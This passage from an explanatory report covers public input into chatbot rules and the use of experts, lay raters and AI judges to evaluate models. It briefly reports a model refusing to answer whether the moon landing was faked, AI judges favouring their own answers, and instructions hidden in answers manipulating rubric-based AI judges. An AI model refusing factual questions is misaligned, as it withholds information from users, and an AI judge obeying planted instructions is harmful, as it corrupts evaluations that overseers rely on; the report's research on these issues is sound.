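About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It also answered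 contentious questions that have a factual answer more often. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model follows its constitution, so the lower bias is encouraging but does not prove that the model does what the participants wanted. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which are much of the difficulty in setting norms. The researchers had the final say over the wording and selection of the rules, and the public model was an experiment, not a product. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, crediting this research.

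### OpenAI's test of its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking.

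To find out what the Spec implied, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model use it to rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that people endorse the Spec. If it refers to choices between two answers, random guessing would produce 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training involved human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people because of that training rather than the Spec.

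To turn the disagreements into proposed amendments, an OpenAI researcher read the responses and drafted changes, while a reasoning model drafted others and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer together. Staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They had some good reasons not to defer to the participants automatically. For example, a person who judges one political message at a time is not prompted to consider what would happen if someone generated a million of them. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the amendments matched what they had meant. It has since released CoVal, a dataset it calls experimental, for studying which values lie behind such disagreements.

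### Meta's weekend forum

Meta came closest to a deliberative assembly in October 2023, when it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots. They discussed the proposals in small video groups, where software managed the turns, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

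Participants rated each proposal privately before and after the weekend, without having to reach a group verdict, and Stanford reported the averages for each country. A control group of 1,108 people filled in both surveys without taking part in the discussions. Subtracting the change in the control group from the change among participants gives an estimate of the forum's effect. In the United States, for example, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points among participants, and the estimated effect of the forum was 0.60 points.

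The researchers made this comparison for 36 measures in each country. Of the 144 estimated effects, 30 were statistically significant, while about seven would be expected by chance. The forum therefore changed some opinions but left most roughly the same.

The table gives the percentage of participants who favoured three proposals about a chatbot's memory, before and after the forum.

| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
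|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 41.6 → 30.2 | 33.7 → 24.7 | 44.9 → 37.9 | 43.7 → 34.0 |
| If the user is informed | 78.0 → 77.6 | 77.0 → 74.4 | 73.1 → 84.4 | 67.2 → 74.5 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |

Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, writes for Meta that agreement with the second proposal rose because of the deliberations. The results support this claim only in Spain. Support fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and in the United States the control group's average rating changed as much as the participants'.

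Meta also kept the final say. In 2024 Broxmeyer said only that the findings "can help plan for future work". By March 2026, Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credited the forum with influencing the company's user notifications, its chatbots' memory of conversations and its choice of a more neutral default style. The page cites an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations if users know about it, but does not mention that people in all four countries preferred the version that let them delete the history. Outsiders cannot tell which of these decisions Meta would have made anyway.

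### What followed in 2026

Other companies have joined Meta in this approach. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum involving Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, with results published in 2026. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents doing medical or financial tasks, but became more open to this if the user had to approve the final step. The lab planned another forum for later in 2026, with more companies.

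AI companies still write the rules themselves. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that it had outside help from experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but criticises Anthropic for leaving open who controls the amendments.

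American governments have also consulted the public, mostly about laws and public services rather than how a chatbot should answer. California invited every resident to join an online programme. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources and setting rules for safe use (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)), but they were volunteers rather than a random sample. Snohomish County in Washington State used random selection to choose its participants. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

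### Whom do users accept as moderators?

None of these exercises tested whether other people accept rules more readily when a citizen panel has shaped them. The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' experiment on content moderation. They recruited 93 American Facebook users through Mechanical Turk and showed each four decisions to remove a post or leave it up. The posts were real and contentious, and involved hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers attributed each decision to a different moderator: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. In fact, they had assigned the decisions at random, which let them separate the effect of the moderator from that of the outcome.

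Participants answered five questions about each decision, covering their satisfaction with it, the moderator's trustworthiness and fairness, and whether Facebook should keep using that kind of moderator and give it authority. The combined score had a range of 20 points. Expert panels scored highest, 1.7 points above user juries, 1.8 above algorithms and one point above contractors, though the difference from contractors could be due to chance.

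Participants then compared the four directly. Some named more than one.

| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| User jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do better than experts because juries are democratic. Instead, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, and 26% thought that nobody would vet them properly. A quarter praised the experts' training, although the survey included very little information about who the experts were.

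Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the experts' lead over juries. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores. Part of this effect came from the measure itself, since one of its five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision, but Pan and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately. A company should therefore not expect a citizen panel to win over people who dislike the resulting rule.

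The experiment is weaker evidence about who should write rules. It measured whether people accept a moderator, not whether they have good reason to, and it covered only the enforcement of existing rules. Someone can want a trained person to apply hate speech rules and still want the public to decide what the rules are. Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft moderation guidelines, which goes further than their results, as their limitations section implies.

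### The case for letting the public decide

The argument for giving lay people authority over norms begins with the fact that expertise doesn't settle questions of value. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers disagreed about whether a chatbot should have to say it is an AI. Their training can help them predict how patients will react to a disclaimer, but it gives them no special authority over how to weigh honesty against warmth. If no profession can supply the right answer, the next best thing is a procedure that people can accept as fair. Huang and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles widely held to be fair instead of trying to program in the true moral theory.

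The people who live with a rule also have a claim to help shape it. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes this as a right to speak about a policy's contents and to understand why it was adopted. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* makes the practical argument that in a polarised country, no expert definition of politically unbiased AI will satisfy every side.

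Most rules depend on facts as well as values. Whether chatbots should refuse to give dietary advice to cancer patients depends partly on how often the advice is wrong and where patients would turn instead. A panel that guesses wrong about either could cause harm even if its rule perfectly expresses its values. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the public set the objectives and experts write rules to achieve them. In a trial on mental health, about 96% of the public agreed with the objectives, and scores based on the experts' rules had a correlation of 0.84 with human experts' assessments. But translating an objective such as "be supportive" into rules involves further value judgments, so the public would need to check the rules as well.

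### Four objections to citizen panels

None of the three company samples represents everyone who uses chatbots. Anthropic's covered one country, OpenAI's left out people who cannot read English, and only about 9% of the people interviewed for Meta's forum took part. Chang and colleagues weighted their results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say the results apply to each country's general population. But weighting cannot correct for an interest in spending a weekend talking about AI, which the control group shared. A stronger defence of the samples is that the alternative is usually a small group of employees, who represent the public far less well. Random selection would help, but small assemblies would still leave gaps. About 13% of purely random groups of 40 would include nobody from a community that makes up 5% of the population (0.95^40).

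Sponsors can also influence the result through their choice of questions. Meta set its forum's agenda, and OpenAI wrote the prompts. Anthropic's researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their model had no means of reporting anything. Agents that can send messages could now follow such a rule, so the public's view of it would have been useful. Organisers have tried to limit this influence by having outsiders vet the briefings, letting participants write their own statements and publishing the data. These measures make slanted questions easier to detect, but they don't let participants ask whether a company should build the product at all. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could set its own agenda, but it would need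 some way to get companies to act on its conclusions.

The worry that participants are poorly informed applies most clearly to those consulted by Anthropic and OpenAI, who gave their opinions without a briefing or discussion. Meta's forum provided both. Before it, 14% of German participants had no opinion on whether chatbots meant for information should be consistent and predictable; afterwards, 3% had none. They may have learned more, or just become more willing to answer after a weekend on the subject. Briefings also give the sponsor another chance to frame the issue, which makes it more important to have them vetted independently.

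No company has promised to follow a panel's recommendations. A critic could call the exercises market research, since a company can adopt the popular suggestions that suit it and ignore the rest. Companies can reply that a binding vote would be reckless when participants have not seen the evidence on misuse and will not be responsible for the consequences. That justifies letting companies reject recommendations, but not without explanation. Meta says it publishes updates on what it does with each forum's results. OpenAI went a little further by separating the proposals it adopted from those it did not. A company could commit in advance to saying whether it will adopt each recommendation and why, and let the panel reply in public before the rule takes effect.

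## Professional work: expert graders and their cost

Citizen panels can help decide whether a chatbot should draft contracts at all, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether a particular contract protects the client. Professionals are expensive, and they take far longer to check a contract or a budget than a crowdworker takes to compare two chatbot answers. Developers therefore have to decide what to ask professionals and how much of the judging they can leave to cheaper raters or AI models.

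### Professionals comparing work blind

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on work that people do for a living. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their past work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, and take a professional about seven hours on average. In an example from OpenAI's 2026 conference presentation of *GDPval*, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations.

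For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation graded the results. They saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work by AI models and human professionals. They then ranked the work and explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

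Two graders agreed 71% of the time. The researchers scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then subtracted the gap between two graders' scores from 1. Graders who chose by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is modest. Chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o beat the human professional one time in eight, and two graders who each picked it at random that often would agree 78% of the time. Consistent with this, agreement was highest for the weakest models.

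If one piece of work really is better and graders err independently, the formula Spencer applied to juries implies that each grader is right about 82% of the time. But some of the disagreement may be about taste, since graders also considered style and appearance.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. The 2025 paper called this just over half, but Patwardhan and colleagues corrected it to "just under half" in the ICLR conference version. In OpenAI's 2026 presentation, the top model reached about 74%. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped its own version of GDPval from its main index in October but still lists the test as an additional evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

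Counting ties as wins for the model overstates its performance. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 10% and lost 50% would appear to equal the professionals, even though it lost more often than it won.

Presentation also affected the verdicts. Claude stood out for formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for following instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Arena's voters also respond to formatting, but formatting is part of the work when the task is to produce a slide deck or a client report.

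A win rate does not show how bad the losing work was. OpenAI had other professionals review GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning it could do serious harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. They judged roughly another quarter unfit for use. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

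The verdicts also apply only to the tasks as OpenAI set them. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that these tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole job.

### Two ways of asking the same lawyers

In GDPval, experts judge which piece of work is better, while HealthBench and similar tests use lists of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising an indemnification clause to favour the client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task, with instructions to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and willingness to take a position.

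The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer saw one document of each level and either compared them in pairs or scored them with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next.

| | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
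|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The researchers calculated the rank correlations by pooling the lawyers' judgments on each task and comparing the resulting order with the intended one. With three levels, the correct order scores 1, swapping two neighbours scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. The average would be 0.9 if four tasks in five were ordered correctly and the rest had one such swap. Random orders average zero, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

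The gap between individual judgments was much smaller, and pooling them widened it. The study collected about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 independent judgments are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The 64% figure is a rough guide, because the researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes.

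A likely reason for the rubrics' poor result is that they rarely distinguished between the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that documents of different levels earned on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A rubric can award a point for mentioning a deadline, but may give no credit for a deeper analysis of what happens if the client misses it. People also tend to find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one on its own. Differences in strictness probably don't explain the result, because each lawyer scored all three levels of a task, so a harsh lawyer would have marked all three down.

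In translation, the choice of rater mattered more than the scoring method. In law, one pool of experts gave very different results depending on the question they were asked. The method may matter more there because the quality of legal work depends less on errors that a rater can point to. Comparing two documents does not show why one won or whether either was good enough to send to a client. A rubric at least shows which points a document missed.

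### What the constructed levels leave open

Nobody established that each "excellent" document was better than its "good" counterpart, so the intended order is not a gold label in the usual sense. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 picked the excellent document over the good one only 69 times out of 100. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose levels that were hard to tell apart, so some of the lawyers' apparent mistakes may have been sound judgments.

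Length is a bigger problem, because the higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A program that counted words would have picked the higher-level document far more often than the lawyers did. The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs after Claude had rewritten the lower-level document to be longer than the excellent one. The share of judgments that favoured the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

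To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, both in percentage points,

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent documents was therefore associated with length. With length balanced, they would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the figures come from different sets of documents and rubric scores may depend on length too.

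This does not prove that the lawyers were biased, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions and risks. But they typically spent less than two minutes on each pair, and Yang and colleagues accept that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

Claude's instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together, but real work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The study is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences that comparisons detected, but weaker evidence that comparisons measure legal quality. Another set of rubrics might have done better.

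### Who should write the criteria

If developers do use criteria, who writes them affects what the criteria cover. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services to write criteria for chatbot answers. Five AI models did the same. All of them first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after seeing three answers.

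The experts set specific requirements. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre. Lay people cared more about plain language, layout and whether they could afford the food. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. For a question from a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, one model's criterion was that the answer should give clear dietary advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

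The groups differed most clearly on safety. Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 safety criteria before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards, while lay people wrote none at either stage. The models' average fell from 1.2 to 0.2. When one answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion to exclude them, but the models did not flag them. A checklist written by lay people might pass the low-fat diet for pancreatic cancer because it would have no safety criterion.

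Seeing the answers also made the three groups' criteria more alike, because everyone began to describe features that were already on the page. Szymanski and colleagues therefore propose using each group at a different stage:

1. Experts write detailed criteria from the request alone, so that a fluent answer cannot lower their standards.
2. AI models add routine checks, such as whether an answer covers everything in the request, and help people turn vague wishes into testable statements.
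3. Lay people add criteria about clarity and presentation while they try out the product.
4. Experts review the answers for errors and omissions, if the budget allows.

Saving money on the last stage may be a mistake, since the dietitians wrote most of their safety criteria after seeing the answers. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The study was small, used models from 2024, and did not measure whether any group's criteria lead to more accurate scores.

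### What a rating costs

Patwardhan and colleagues found that a professional took 109 minutes on average to grade a GDPval task for the first time. At median wages, that costs $86, about a quarter of the $361 it costs to have a professional do the task. With nine gradings for each of 220 tasks, evaluating one model would cost about $170,000. Graders probably get faster when they see a task again, but people with this much experience earn more than the median wage.

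Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those at large law firms. These rates are estimates, not actual payments, and the law firm lawyers worked for free. At the lower rate, a typical comparison costs $4.00 and a typical rubric score costs $9.85.

Parrish and colleagues' crowdworkers, by comparison, earned between $0.15 and $0.55 per question. A crowd of k lay raters is cheaper than one expert if

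cost of a lay rating < cost of an expert rating ÷ k.

If Resnick and colleagues' figure of about eight lay raters to one journalist applied elsewhere, these would be the break-even prices:

| Expert rating | Cost | Break-even price of a lay rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physician rating a whole health answer (Bologna and colleagues) | $1.66 | $0.21 |
| Lawyer comparing two documents, at $125 an hour | $4.00 | $0.50 |
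| Lawyer scoring a document with a rubric, at $125 an hour | $9.85 | $1.23 |
| Lawyer comparing two documents, at $1,000 an hour | $32.00 | $4.00 |
| Professional grading a GDPval task | $86.00 | $10.75 |

At Parrish and colleagues' rates, eight lay ratings cost between $1.20 and $4.40. That is far less than $86, but it could be more than the cost of a physician's rating or a quick comparison by a lawyer, so a crowd is not always cheaper than an expert, especially one who works fast.

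Even the GDPval saving depends on lay raters spending much less time than experts. If eight people each took 109 minutes, the break-even price of $10.75 each would be $5.92 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A lay rater who spends two minutes on work that took a professional seven hours costs little, but will probably judge it by its appearance. The figure of eight is uncertain even for news, and may not apply to law or medicine.

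Factors other than pay also limit the use of experts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts tired of repetitive tasks, found it hard to write evaluation criteria and worried about their knowledge becoming training data. The team eventually combined the experts' ratings with its own judgment and an AI judge's scores.

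### Why a shared error breaks the sum

The break-even sum assumes that enough lay ratings can always replace an expert's, which is false if lay raters share an error. Suppose the correct score for an answer is the same whoever rates it. Every lay rating contains a shared error b, plus individual error that averages zero and has variance s². The average of k lay ratings then has an expected squared error of

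b² + s²/k.

If an expert's expected squared error is e², the crowd matches the expert when

k = s² / (e² − b²).

On a five-point scale with s² = 2 and e² = 0.25, matching the expert takes eight lay raters if they have no shared error, 13 if their shared error is 0.3 points, and 23 if it is 0.4 points. With 23 raters, each lay rating would have to cost less than a twenty-third of the expert's for the crowd to be cheaper. If the shared error is half a point, no crowd is large enough. If most lay people would give the low-fat diet four or five points when it deserves one, their shared error is far above half a point.

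A ratio such as eight to one is also an average over many items, so it can be accurate overall and still fail badly on the few questions that mislead nearly everyone. If developers tried to save money by sending an answer to an expert only when lay raters disagreed, the expert would never see the errors that lay raters share, because those raters would agree with one another.

### AI models as substitute judges

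An AI judge can grade thousands of answers for much less than people charge. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which uses GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and AI models often favour their own answers, so it is least dependable for comparing OpenAI's best models with their rivals. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

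The method of asking matters for AI judges too. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order more often by comparing pairs than by using the rubrics. Agreement with lawyers is a separate measure. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4's order and the lawyers' was only 0.375 for comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did better, at 0.611 and 0.242, so a more capable model does not necessarily agree more closely with experts.

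An AI judge can miss serious errors even when it has the experts' criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study that used an exam for the country's public procurement appeals board. The AI judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three AI-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. The review also reports that instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based AI judges in 56.9% of attempts on average.

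Developers can instead tune an AI judge until it reproduces experts' labels. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the company Forum AI describes how it did this for AI-written news. Senior experts explained their judgments in interviews, which the company turned into written standards. A largely separate group of experts then used those standards to label a set of answers, and the company adjusted the AI judge to match their labels.

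On whether answers were politically neutral, the experts' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72. The AI judge's F1 score against their consensus was 0.86. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive labels that were right (precision, P) with the share of true positives that it found (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Unlike alpha, F1 does not correct for chance agreement, so these figures do not show that the AI judge was more reliable than the experts. Forum AI also reports that its tuned judges did much better than untuned models at assessing the quality of news sources, but it was evaluating its own method. When experts still disagreed, a larger group decided, by majority vote if necessary. The judge therefore learned a single answer even where the company accepted that experts could reasonably differ.

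Tuning a judge to lay ratings is cheaper than tuning it to expert ratings, but the judge then reproduces lay raters' errors as well as their preferences. Wen and colleagues trained a judge of this kind, a reward model, on Arena votes.

Developers who use an AI judge therefore need fewer human labels, but they still need some to tune the judge and others, which it has not seen, to test it. Measuring a 66% agreement rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 345 expert labels (1.96² × 0.66 × 0.34 / 0.05²), which would cost roughly $30,000 at GDPval's $86 each. Developers also need new labels when the models under test change, because a judge that works on weak models may fail on stronger ones. The labelled sample should include answers that the AI judge and lay raters all approve, since an error they share would otherwise go unnoticed.
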